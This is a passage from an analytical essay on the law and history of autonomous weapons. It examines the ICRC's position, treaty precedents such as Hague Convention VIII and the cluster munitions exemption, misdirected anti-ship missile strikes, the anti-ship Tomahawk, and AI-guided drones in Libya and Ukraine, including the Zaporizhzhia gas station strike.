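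### Whether anyone can complete the judgment at activation

Sari's main objection to the ICRC is that it asks for something nobody can do. Individuation, the last part of the duty to verify a target, cannot happen until the weapon has found one. The duty therefore continues after launch, when only the weapon can carry it out.

He also doubts that the ICRC can separate the technical tasks it lets machines perform from the legal judgments it reserves for people. A weapon that compares a signal with its library already gathers information and assesses its reliability, which are two of the four tasks involved in verification. If people had to complete all four before activating the weapon, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Since the ICRC would permit some autonomous weapons, Sari thinks it should drop the claim that people may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

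In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sari adds that the ICRC's position conflicts with its own account of precautions. The ICRC says that attackers must gather information up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, during it, and that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves. If the attack begins at activation, an autonomous weapon must itself gather information afterwards. He also notes that the ICRC rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance. The ICRC's partial exception for objects that are military by nature, the only targets it would allow, weakens this last point.

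The ICRC can answer that a person may know something about every member of a group without having examined each one. Suppose a navy has closed a strait to civilian ships, confirmed that none remain, and kept its own ships out. If every ship that could reach the strait within the next hour is an enemy warship, any ship the missile hits will be one. The captain can therefore judge that the attack will hit a military objective without knowing which ship it will hit.

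The text of the law gives this view some support. Sari explains that attackers must do everything "feasible" to verify that targets are military, because the states that drafted the law rejected an absolute duty to ensure it. The ICRC likewise asks users to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". Sari also quotes Daniele Amoroso's view that settling the proportionality calculation in advance is legally adequate only for autonomous weapons that cannot loiter and are on planned missions. This supports the idea that tight limits can make an early judgment good enough, but it also suggests that Harpy already exceeds those limits because it can loiter.

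The answer works well for the closed strait, but the missile still has to distinguish a ship from a wave. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call that step part of a legal assessment, but the choice affects how long and how widely a weapon may search. If a machine may carry out part of the assessment, a better sensor can justify a longer search over a larger area. If people must complete the assessment beforehand, a better sensor helps only by making the weapon more predictable, and how much people know about the area sets the limit.

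Sari describes three ways to meet the duties that remain after launch. The weapon could send its data back to a person for a decision, which would slow the attack. The weapon itself could weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detected civilians or civilian objects at risk. The third option resembles the ICRC's limit to places without civilians, except that the weapon enforces it during flight. A cautious commander could use both, so that a mistake about who was in the area would kill civilians only if the sensor also failed.

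### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

A factor of five million is large enough to question whether the CBU-105 and Harpy are the same sort of weapon. The factor alone doesn't settle that question, but a difference this large affects what people can check. An analyst can check everything in a drone image of 7 hectares, but Harpy's assumed area contains about 5,700 patches of that size. Checking them all at one minute each would take 95 hours, and by then most of the vehicles seen on the first day would have moved.

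A commander can therefore rely on inspection for an area of 7 hectares, but for 400 square kilometres usually has to rely on general beliefs about the area, such as that nobody there operates a civilian radar with a similar signal. The larger area and longer search are enough to change the kind of judgment the commander makes.

It makes sense, then, for the rules to depend on whether a weapon's users can inspect the whole search area. Whether they can depends on their staff and surveillance and on what the area contains, as well as its size. Forty analysts with continuous drone coverage could check the 400 square kilometres in under two and a half hours, and an empty stretch of ocean may need hardly any checking. In a crowded market, even 7 hectares may be too much for one person to assess.

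This approach does not answer those who object to any machine selecting a human being. Asaro would object as strongly to a weapon that searched one room for two seconds and killed whoever matched its profile as to one that searched a city. The ICRC and Article 36 implicitly accept that limits are not enough for weapons that select people, since both would ban them altogether. Measurable limits are better suited to weapons that attack objects, where the main worry is that they will hit the wrong thing.

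### Why nobody has agreed a number

Those who want limits on time and area have not said what the limits should be. The ICRC gives no figures, Article 36 asks users to limit both "sufficiently", and Cook sets no passing score. The July 2024 draft from the Geneva talks, which Article 36 reproduces, called on states to limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of operations but gave no figures.

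The main difficulty is that one number would suit very few places. Suppose a treaty allowed a search of 10 square kilometres for one hour. Far out at sea, this might be needlessly strict, because there could be nothing civilian within a hundred kilometres. In a city with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, it would allow a weapon to search among 50,000 people. SIPRI (2023), the peace research institute in Stockholm, reports a similar problem with proposals to ban unpredictable weapons. Several states argue that a weapon's predictability often depends on the context.

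Cook concedes that his test would leave a large grey area, which states would probably exploit. He replies that the rule on proportionality is just as vague, and that courts everywhere are used to weighing several factors. This is fair, but courts usually know the facts of the case they are judging. A crew often sets the area and duration of a search before launch, and another state would have trouble finding out what those settings were, so even a numerical limit would be hard to verify.

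States have nevertheless put numbers into earlier weapons treaties, so the difficulty can be overcome. They could set separate limits for the open sea, empty land and populated areas, or require commanders to set and record a maximum time and area for each mission. Under the second option, commanders would choose the limits themselves, but investigators could later compare those limits with what the commander knew about the area at launch.

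## Whether armed forces accepted the gap

The argument from precedent assumes that armed forces have long accepted weapons that go on acting after human control over them ends. A treaty of 1907 bears on this assumption because it allows a drifting mine to stay active for up to an hour after control of it ends. "Accepted" could mean that governments agreed in writing to permit a weapon, kept it in service after it hit the wrong thing, or went on buying it without discussing the matter. A signed rule is the best evidence of acceptance, because somebody had to think about the question before signing.

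### An hour for a drifting mine

Hague Convention VIII governs naval mines that explode when a ship touches them. Nobody picks the ship that sets off such a mine, so it has a gap in choice as well as a gap in time. The first article, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, contains three prohibitions:

- States may not lay unanchored mines unless these become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them.
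- They may not lay anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings.
- They may not use torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark.

The hour starts when human control ends, so it is a legal limit on the time lag. Anchored mines have no such limit and may stay armed for years if their cables hold. This difference makes sense given the area that ships would have to avoid. In a steady current of 2 knots, a drifting mine travels 2 nautical miles in an hour and 48 in a day. A captain who did not know the direction of the current would have to avoid about 13 square nautical miles after the first hour and about 7,200 after the first day. An anchored mine stays where someone laid it. Whatever the diplomats' reasons, their rules allow a long lag only where the danger does not spread.

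The torpedo rule sets no time limit. It allows a torpedo to run towards its "mark" without further control, but requires it to become harmless if it misses, so that it does not endanger other ships. Torpedoes in 1907 could not home on anything, so the mark was the ship at which a person had aimed. The rule is hard to apply to a weapon sent against any ship of a certain class, because such a weapon has no mark to miss until its sensor finds one.

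Supporters of continuity can fairly say that states knowingly permitted a weapon that sinks a ship no human has picked, though critics can reply that the permission came with a duty to build weapons that disarm themselves. The treaty is weak evidence for either side. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war, partly because it binds its parties only if every state fighting in the war has joined. It also covers only contact mines, which excludes modern mines that react to a ship's noise or magnetic field, including CAPTOR. The study still concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

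### Five conditions for a submunition

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small bombs over an area. Many of these bombs fail to explode on landing and kill people later. The treaty text on the website of the Parliament of Australia exempts a munition from the ban if it meets five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
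- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each submunition can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The BONUS and SMArt artillery shells, which carry two submunitions each, fit this description, but the CBU-105, which carries 40 skeets, does not. Counting the CBU-105's ten canisters instead of its skeets would not change this, because the treaty requires fewer than ten. A state that has joined the treaty may therefore fire BONUS at a column of tanks but may not drop a CBU-105 on it, although in both weapons a sensor determines which vehicle to strike.

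This exemption is the best treaty evidence for the continuity view. It requires the sensor, so a shell with nine heavy bomblets that fell at random would be banned. More than a hundred governments have therefore accepted a rule that treats selection by a sensor as better than no selection.

The exemption does not show that the states that agreed to it consider target selection by a munition as good as selection by a person. Its stated purpose is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", so the comparison is with bomblets that hit whatever is beneath them. None of the five conditions limits how long, or over how large an area, the munition may search before it releases its submunitions. A drone that circled a valley for six hours and then dropped nine submunitions could meet all five. The negotiators were probably thinking of artillery shells, which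 arrive within minutes at a place that people chose. The exemption is also not a general approval, because the rest of the law of war applies to BONUS as it does to any other shell.

### Two merchant ships

Governments' reactions when a seeker finds the wrong object are a harder test of acceptance than treaties, which record what governments agreed to in advance. Two strikes on merchant ships provide such a test.

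On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocets, French anti-ship missiles with radar seekers, at a British naval force. According to the Royal Navy (2021), the pilots hoped to hit an aircraft carrier, but the missiles locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship, and twelve men died. In April 1983, a defence minister, Peter Blaker, told Parliament that British ships had fired chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar. The missiles then "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the Conveyor at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983).

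In *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, Brooks (2022), a former officer on the Conveyor, reconstructs the attack from ships' logs, declassified reports and witness accounts. The Argentine pilots approached at low altitude and climbed twice to look for ships. On the second climb they detected two large ships behind a smaller one and selected the largest, which was probably the carrier Hermes. They fired from within 30 miles. The missiles covered about 10 miles a minute, so they took at most three minutes to arrive, in which time a ship at 30 knots moves only 1.5 nautical miles.

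The seekers switched on about five miles from where Hermes should have been. Brooks thinks they briefly locked on to chaff, lost it and searched again. Hermes and the Conveyor were ahead of them. Hermes had turned its bow towards the missiles and was trailing chaff, while the Conveyor was side-on to them. A ship's side reflects more radar than its bow, and the missiles turned towards the Conveyor.

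The agreed defence was for the Conveyor to point its stern at the missiles, but the flagship ordered it on to a heading of 040 degrees. Brooks suspects an error in the message, because a turn of 40 degrees to port, instead of a turn to 040, would have pointed the stern at the missiles. If he is right, the British made the last human decision that affected which ship the Exocets hit, and they made it after the launch.

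If the pilots had chosen Hermes, the missiles hit the wrong target. But Blaker told Parliament that the missiles "were fired at the carrier battle group", and the Conveyor was sailing with that group. The American definition allows a group of ships to be a specific target, so under it the attack might count as a success. The hit was also probably lawful, because the Conveyor had delivered fighter jets to the carriers four days earlier and was carrying helicopters, cluster bombs and aviation fuel.

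On 12 December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii, an American F/A-18 fighter fired a Harpoon missile with no explosive in it at an old hulk. The missile instead hit the Jagvivek, an Indian freighter on its way to Singapore. *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that it tore into the ship's superstructure and killed a crewman. According to the U.S. Navy, the shot passed close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile to guide on it instead of the original target". *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports the Navy as saying that the guidance system had locked on to the ship.

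The pilot fired from too far away to see either vessel. The Harpoon had a range of 65 miles and a speed of 684 miles an hour, so it was in the air for less than six minutes. The published evidence does not suggest that the seeker was broken in either attack. Both seekers searched for a ship and found one, and both lags were far shorter than a Tomahawk's. The attacks went wrong because a second ship matched the target profile, as one would expect from Becker's model of a missile among escorts.

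The reaction to the Jagvivek strike suggests the conditions under which navies accept such missiles. The State Department telephoned the Indian embassy to apologize, and an embassy spokesman said that India planned no official protest. Harpoon stayed in service, as did Exocet after 1982. The Navy defended the shot by saying that the freighter had entered a closed area, that the Navy had given notice four days earlier, and that crews normally searched the range for ships before firing. It did not argue that anti-ship missiles sometimes hit other ships. The Navy thus regarded the missile as acceptable on a range without other ships.

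The freighter's captain disputed the Navy's account. He said range staff had given him a course to steer and told him he was clear of the area 40 minutes before the missile struck. Whoever was right, the precaution failed in peacetime, on the Navy's own range, with days to prepare. A commander who relies on an empty sea in wartime will usually have less time and less control over shipping.

### Why the anti-ship Tomahawk went out of service

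Armed forces have also given up weapons that search for their targets. The best-documented case is the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. According to CSIS, the U.S. Navy removed all of these missiles from its warships in 1994 and later converted them to another version. Critics could cite this as evidence that the Navy tried a wide gap and decided against it.

The Tomahawk could search for its target. *Outlaw Shark*, a history by the retired American admiral Holland, describes the first test flight, in December 1976. The missile flew 175 nautical miles towards the target and then another 173 in a search pattern before it found the ship. At the Tomahawk's usual speed, the search would have taken about 22 minutes. Holland calls the test the first long-range flight by an anti-ship cruise missile with no link to a controller. The search pattern imitated how American scout bombers searched at the Battle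 of Midway in 1942.

A history by the U.S. Naval Institute attributes the missile's short career to the difficulty of finding the right ship, because the fleet could not then identify and target ships several hundred miles away. *Before and After Outlaw Shark*, by Hess and Holland, explains that in exercises in the 1970s and early 1980s, the Navy's sensors did not report all the other ships near the target, any of which might attract the missile. Reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive, and new ones came once or twice an hour. On a full-range flight, a 20-minute delay multiplies the area that could contain the ship by about 2.7.

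Naval Gazing's blog post *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), which draws on a book by the naval historian Norman Friedman, reports the results of one simulation in the 1980s.

| Outcome | Missiles | Share of the 139 fired |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended target | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| None of these | 61 | 44% |

For every two missiles that hit the intended ship, about one hit a neutral ship. The Navy's goal was for 90 percent of missiles to hit the original target. Half of them hit some enemy warship, which would have been a respectable result if any enemy warship had been acceptable, but the Navy judged the weapon by whether it hit the ship that people had chosen. That makes the missile harder to cite as a precedent for autonomous selection, though the Navy may have set that standard only because a carrier is worth more than an escort.

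The timing, however, better fits the explanation that the Navy withdrew the missile because it had few targets left. By the later 1980s, a new satellite system was reporting all surface ships, including neutral ones, to the fleet within seconds. Hess and Holland write that by the time the Navy had fully deployed the equipment, the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its distant warship patrols and most Tomahawks had become land-attack weapons. The Navy therefore knew more about merchant traffic than ever before when it withdrew the missile, although the missile still flew for half an hour without updates.

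The Navy also had a financial reason to convert its anti-ship Tomahawks for land attack. It launched 297 land-attack Tomahawks in the 1991 Gulf War, so it had an obvious use for converted missiles and little use for the originals. Poor targeting probably explains why few officers fought to keep the anti-ship version, and the end of the Cold War explains why the Navy could do without it. Neither reason implies that the Navy had decided a missile should not select a ship. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* mentions a plan for a successor, which the Navy would have been unlikely to consider if it had made such a decision. LOCAAS is stronger evidence of restraint, because Pentagon leaders rejected it specifically over the risk of unintended attacks.

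### What the data link was for

The two-way satellite link on later Tomahawks seems to have been added to make an expensive missile more useful, so it is weak evidence that armed forces thought the older missiles had left people out for too long. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a controller can use the link to redirect the missile, have it wait near a place where a target may emerge, and check that it is working properly. These functions are useful whether or not anyone worries about human control. The link also could not have restored a human choice of target, because people already chose the point the land-attack Tomahawk flies to.

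The link does show that the Navy did not value the long time lag for its own sake. Designers could have narrowed the gap in information by giving the anti-ship version updates in flight. The Soviet Navy did this for its own missiles, accepting the risk to the aircraft that found ships and passed on their positions. Naval Gazing explains that American submarine doctrine ruled this out, because submarines relied on stealth and avoided transmitting. The U.S. Navy therefore accepted the gap to keep its submarines hidden.

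LOCAAS faced a similar trade-off. According to Work, a data link could have let it request further input from an operator during a long search, but the Pentagon fielded nothing because such a link would have been expensive and vulnerable. Armed forces have often tolerated a long lag because the remedy was too expensive, too easy to jam or too likely to reveal a submarine. This is a weaker kind of acceptance than the argument from precedent needs, because tolerating a lag for these reasons does not mean they considered the remedy unnecessary.

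### Practice that nobody debated

Some scholars agree that existing weapons have set a precedent and are troubled by how it came about. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms arise when engineers design a weapon, officers write procedures for it and crews get used to working with it, as well as when governments debate them in public. The resulting standards of what is appropriate in practice, which they call procedural norms, can conflict with more fundamental norms and with what the public expects.

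Bode and Tom Watts apply this idea to air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). Over several decades, armed forces automated more and more of the work of detecting, tracking and firing at aircraft and missiles. Operators were left to supervise a process that is often too fast and complex to question. This reduced role came to look normal without any conference approving it, and states can now cite it as an example of adequate human control.

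If this account is right, it undermines the argument from precedent without disputing its history. Supporters cite long practice as a sign that somebody weighed the question and found the weapons acceptable, but the practice would not show this if it developed one procedure at a time without anybody considering the question.

The history of the anti-ship Tomahawk partly supports Bode and her colleagues. Hess and Holland describe the satellite programme behind the missile's targeting as highly covert, and its details are still classified. They also record objections from within the Navy, none of which was about whether a missile should select which ship to sink. Aviators feared that satellites would weaken the case for patrol aircraft. Those responsible for ships and submarines did not want to pay for the command system, and intelligence officers disliked sharing secret data with crews. Others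 worried that the satellites would have other tasks in a crisis.

But there was some open discussion. In 1976, Congress gave the Navy a year to produce a plan for targeting the missile or lose all the money for it. The negotiators of 1907 and 2008 discussed mines and sensor-fuzed munitions openly enough to write detailed conditions. As far as the texts show, they did not discuss whether selection by a sensor is acceptable in general. The 1907 rules concern weapons that stay dangerous after their purpose has lapsed, and the 2008 exemption concerns wide-area effects and duds.

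The other side replies that long and lawful use is itself evidence. Work writes that weapons with autonomous functions have met the requirements of law and policy for eight decades, and cites LOCAAS as proof that the US military will scrap a promising weapon it cannot trust. Such careful practice may deserve more respect than a debate among diplomats who have never used these weapons. Customary law also develops from practice, often with little debate, so the absence of a vote does not by itself discredit what armed forces have learned.

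How much armed forces have learned depends on which weapons they used, and most of those weapons did not select their own targets. Scharre and Horowitz call the ones that select and engage targets on their own "a few rare exceptions". *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* calls autonomous systems in war "already widespread", but its examples include the ship-launched torpedoes of the First World War, which ran on a set course and did not home. Another example is Javelin, an anti-tank missile that Ukraine has used with great success, but its gunner normally locks it on to a particular tank before firing.

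It takes many attacks without error to establish that a weapon is safe. Suppose a weapon has made n attacks without hitting a wrong object, and each attack carries the same independent chance p of such an error. The chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to be at least 5 percent, p can be at most roughly 3/n. After 300 clean attacks, an error rate of 1 percent is therefore still just plausible, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The anti-ship Tomahawk made no attacks in combat, so its lack of combat errors can't be used to rule out any error rate. Even many clean attacks support confidence only in similar conditions.

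Work's claim that these weapons have proved safe is plausible for the circumstances in which American forces generally used them, though his history does not discuss the Jagvivek. He also wants commanders to investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants. If governments published the results, the weapons' long record of use would be better evidence of their safety. Without published numbers of attacks and errors, outsiders have to take his claim largely on trust, which is close to what Bode and her colleagues object to.

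### Conditions that differ between states

States have not all accepted the same rules, either. Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Belgium ratified the 1907 convention in 1910 and Brazil in 1914, while China acceded in 1917. Argentina, Bolivia and Chile signed in October 1907, but the entry lists no ratification for any of them. Some of the states that helped negotiate the one-hour rule for drifting mines never formally consented to it, although it was a very modest limit.

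The 2008 convention divides states more sharply. Sweden, France and Germany, where companies make BONUS and SMArt, have all joined, and its five conditions let them keep both shells. The United States, Russia and China have not joined. A French officer who fires BONUS at a column of tanks can therefore cite a rule that most governments have accepted, while an American officer who drops a CBU-105 on the same column can cite American practice, but most governments have promised never to use that bomb.

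## What machine recognition changes

The radar seekers that hit the Atlantic Conveyor and the Jagvivek could tell a ship from the sea, but not a freighter from a warship. Some newer weapons carry a camera and software trained on pictures to recognise tanks or rocket launchers. Like the older seekers, they compare a sensor reading with a target profile and steer towards a match. But nobody writes these profiles down as rules, so it is harder to know beforehand what else might match them.

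### Three target profiles

Sensors detect things that usually accompany military objectives, not military objectives as such. This is why the ICRC, in a 2021 statement, called a target profile a "generalized approximation of a type of target." *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, reproduces the statement.

Harpy's target profile is a radar emission. Types of radar differ in frequency, pulse length and pulse repetition rate, so a match with the stored library is good evidence of what is transmitting. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted by Rešlová, remarks that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. A decoy could match, as could a radar of the same type in a neutral country. Engineers can identify most of these possible errors by comparing the library with a catalogue of known transmitters, but they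 will miss any transmitter that nobody has recorded.

A sensor-fuzed munition searches for a hot object the size of a vehicle, as a proxy for a tank with its engine running. A bus, a tractor or a burning wreck may also match. If, for example, the rule requires an object at least five metres long and ten degrees warmer than the ground, anyone who knows it can measure a tractor and find out whether it qualifies. The list of possible errors is longer than Harpy's and changes with the weather, but people can work it out from the rule.

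With learned recognition, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output agrees with the labels. The network then scores each new picture for each class of object, and the weapon treats a score above some threshold as a match. The profile represents whatever features happened to separate the labelled pictures. These may be a turret and tracks, but if most of the tanks in the pictures stood in mud and most of the trucks on asphalt, mud may also raise the score for a tank. Sari calls these features "proxy features" because they replace the features that matter in law.

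Engineers can estimate how often such a network errs by testing it on as many pictures as they like, but they cannot list every object that would match. Kallenborn mentions a study in which changing a single pixel altered what a vision system recognised. Researchers find such pixels by searching for them, so the result is a poor guide to how often mistakes happen by chance. Kallenborn calls the error rate in real use an open question.

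| Target profile | What it stands in for | What else could match | Can people list the errors in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar emission in a library | A working radar of a known type | Decoys, the same radar in other hands, similar civilian signals | Mostly, from a catalogue of transmitters |
| Hot, vehicle-sized object | An armoured vehicle with a warm engine | Buses, tractors, burning wrecks | Largely, by applying the written rule |
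| Image class learned from examples | Whatever features separated the training pictures | Look-alikes, and some objects that no person would confuse with the target | No, people can only estimate a rate from tests |

### Rafael's SPICE-250

According to Janes, a defence publisher, the SPICE-250 glide bomb finds a fixed target by comparing the live picture from its camera with reference data in its memory. The data describe a single place, so a correct match leads the bomb to the building or bridge that people chose. A rocket launcher on a truck moves from place to place, so the bomb needs a profile of the launcher itself.

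Rafael announced this ability, which it calls automatic target recognition, in June 2019. *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019) gives the company's account of an attack. The pilot selects a type of target in flight and assigns a target to each bomb. After release, the bomb uses inertial sensors to reach the area, then switches to recognition and homes in on its assigned target, alone or with a person involved. According to C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), the bomb recognizes targets using 3D models that people load beforehand, and it can distinguish a convoy from other vehicles that it has "learned" to ignore.

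A person thus chooses both the category and the particular target, but the bomb recognises only the category. At an assumed 800 kilometres an hour, the bomb takes seven and a half minutes to glide 100 kilometres, and in that time a truck at 50 kilometres an hour can drive more than six kilometres. If a second launcher of the same type has meanwhile parked near the expected position, the bomb may be unable to tell that it is the wrong one. A better camera helps the bomb tell a launcher from a bus, but helps much less with telling apart two launchers of the same type.

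Gideon Weiss, a marketing manager at Rafael, told C4ISRNET that a person can use the two-way data link to abort or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact. A crew watching the video can check the launcher on the screen and reduce the time lag from minutes to seconds. If jamming cuts the link, or nobody is watching, the last human decision is to release the bomb.

Rafael leaves the rule on secondary targets to the bomb's users, but C4ISRNET adds that an upgrade might let the bomb select a secondary target automatically if customers were interested. This suggests that the 2019 version could not do so. With the upgrade, an order to hit a particular launcher would become an order to hit that launcher or, failing that, any launcher in view.

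Sari points out that an image-guided weapon, unlike Harpy, may detect a vehicle some time before it strikes and must track it until then. Sari also worries about the word "learn", because a weapon that adjusted its own target profile would no longer just apply a category that people had approved. Weiss described a more modest process, in which Rafael could use recordings from earlier launches to improve later recognition. People can review such changes between missions, but they must repeat the tests each time, because correcting one error may introduce another.

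### "Fire, forget and find" in Libya

The weapon most often cited as the first to find and attack people by itself is the Kargu-2, a small, four-rotor Turkish drone that dives on its target. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described a 2020 offensive by forces loyal to the Tripoli government against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of such a system and also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

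The headlines that followed went further than any part of this wording supports. The "or" leaves open which weapon made which attack. "Capability" describes what a weapon can do, and a drone that follows a target its pilot has marked can also finish its attack without a data connection. Only "find" implies that the weapon searched, and the panel did not describe a particular attack in which it did. The panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", which seems to refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems mentioned before it, though *The Verge*, in an article that Rešlová reprints, took it to mean Haftar's forces. The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons supplied to the same side, so the "other loitering munitions" may have included a weapon that can certainly search for targets on its own.

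Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied the account. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the procurement chief İsmail Demir says that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Federico Borsari of CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that STM says an operator must approve each engagement, and that an engineer who worked on the drone told him the same in 2023. The officials, the company and the engineer all had an interest in denying the account, and STM's own advertising had promised machine-learning algorithms for use against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc."

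Kallenborn observes that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control, so witnesses and wreckage alone could not have shown which mode was used. The panel's report is reasonable evidence that UN investigators believed drones capable of autonomous attack were present in Libya, but it is not good evidence that a machine selected and killed anyone there. Neither side of the argument about precedent can rely on it much.

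### Drones that hold a target and drones that find one

Reports from Ukraine often call drones "autonomous" even though a person has already picked the target. The pilot marks a vehicle on a video screen. Software then follows that part of the picture and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes two examples, the Bumblebee drone and an add-on module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. Breaking Defense (2025) puts the autonomous part of the flight at the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which would take 4 to 36 seconds at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour.

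A person chooses the target for these drones shortly before they strike it, so they resemble a missile that locks on before launch. They were rare at first. A study by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found that only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, or about half a percent, definitely used AI guidance. Ukraine aims to put computer vision and AI on every front-line drone, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. In May 2026, Litnarovych's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* still described machine vision as a tool for the final several hundred metres.

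The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites CSIS figures putting the hit rate of small piloted drones at 10 to 20 percent without this guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. On average, an attacker would need fewer than two drones for a hit instead of five to ten. But these figures measure how often a drone reaches its target, and are little evidence of whether it could have recognised one. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters in November 2025 that he could not have hit a recent target 20 kilometres away without AI assistance. Reuters describes the target as "what appeared to be a Russian tank", and the guidance did not help establish whether it was one.

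A weapon can fail to hold even a marked target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. A weapon that finds its own target has to both recognise it and hold it, and can fail at either.

A 2025 strike on Russian military aircraft is harder to classify. Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The software may have only kept tracking a bomber that a pilot had already marked, or it may have searched the airfield and selected one from a group that people had chosen. On a military airfield, the distinction matters less for bystanders because most things that look like a bomber are bombers or decoys.

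There are fewer reports of drones that find their own targets, and the evidence for them is weaker. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* reported in June 2026 that, according to the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, Ukrainian drones had operated with complete autonomy in tests near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that people later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers in the area. That is consistent with Kokhanovskyi's account but does not show what each drone recognised before it dived. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that a Swedish drone had chosen and struck its own target with the help of a map that people had drawn.

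### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, The New York Times, 2026) reports that people programmed a Molniya drone to fly to the gas station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe the drone then selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself.

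Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their reasons. The drone had a camera but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. The missing antenna rules out a pilot on a radio link, but not a flight to fixed coordinates. The code is therefore the most important evidence, but nobody outside the investigation has published an analysis of it. Reporters saw the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from their photographs.

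Even if the account is right, the case involves less machine selection than the phrase "guided entirely by AI" suggests, because people had picked one gas station. If the drone would attack only a propane tank at that station, its task was close to that of a skeet from a CBU-105, which selects one vehicle from a group that people have chosen. If it would attack any propane tank it detected on the way, such as one behind a house, people had not chosen the target.

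The case is also poor evidence about recognition errors. According to Kramer, the drone crashed into a wall while trying to reach the gas station, so it may never have matched a target. Local officials say Russia was deliberately testing these drones on civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. A more accurate network would have made such an attack more precise, but the attack would still have been unlawful.

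### More places, or fewer mistakes

Critics can argue that learned recognition extends machine selection beyond the settings in which armed forces accepted it. A radar seeker needs a ship on open water, and a heat sensor works best above a column of armour. A system with a camera can learn to recognise any class of visible object, and Kramer gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples. Armed forces can therefore use machine selection on roads and in towns, where the older weapons would have been nearly useless.

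The effect of the surroundings is easy to calculate. Let b be the share of real targets among the vehicles that the weapon examines, h the chance that it recognises a real target, and f the chance that it mistakes another vehicle for one. The share of its matches that are real targets is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Suppose a recogniser correctly identifies 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for tanks. In a column where nine vehicles in ten are tanks, 99.9 percent of its matches are tanks. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, only 49 percent are, so about half of its attacks would be on something else. For 99 percent of its matches on that road to be tanks, it could mistake only about one in 10,000 other vehicles for a tank. A good record against massed armour is therefore weak evidence of how the same weapon would perform in traffic.

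Borsari expects less expansion because he thinks armed forces will largely confine machine targeting to cases where reliable training data is plentiful and military objects are easy to distinguish from civilian ones, such as attacks on air defences. That is a sensible policy, but a lack of data may not limit them to such cases for long. Syzov reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its training library. The Ukrainian drone expert Vadym Kushnikov told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained in virtual reality, which requires no combat footage.

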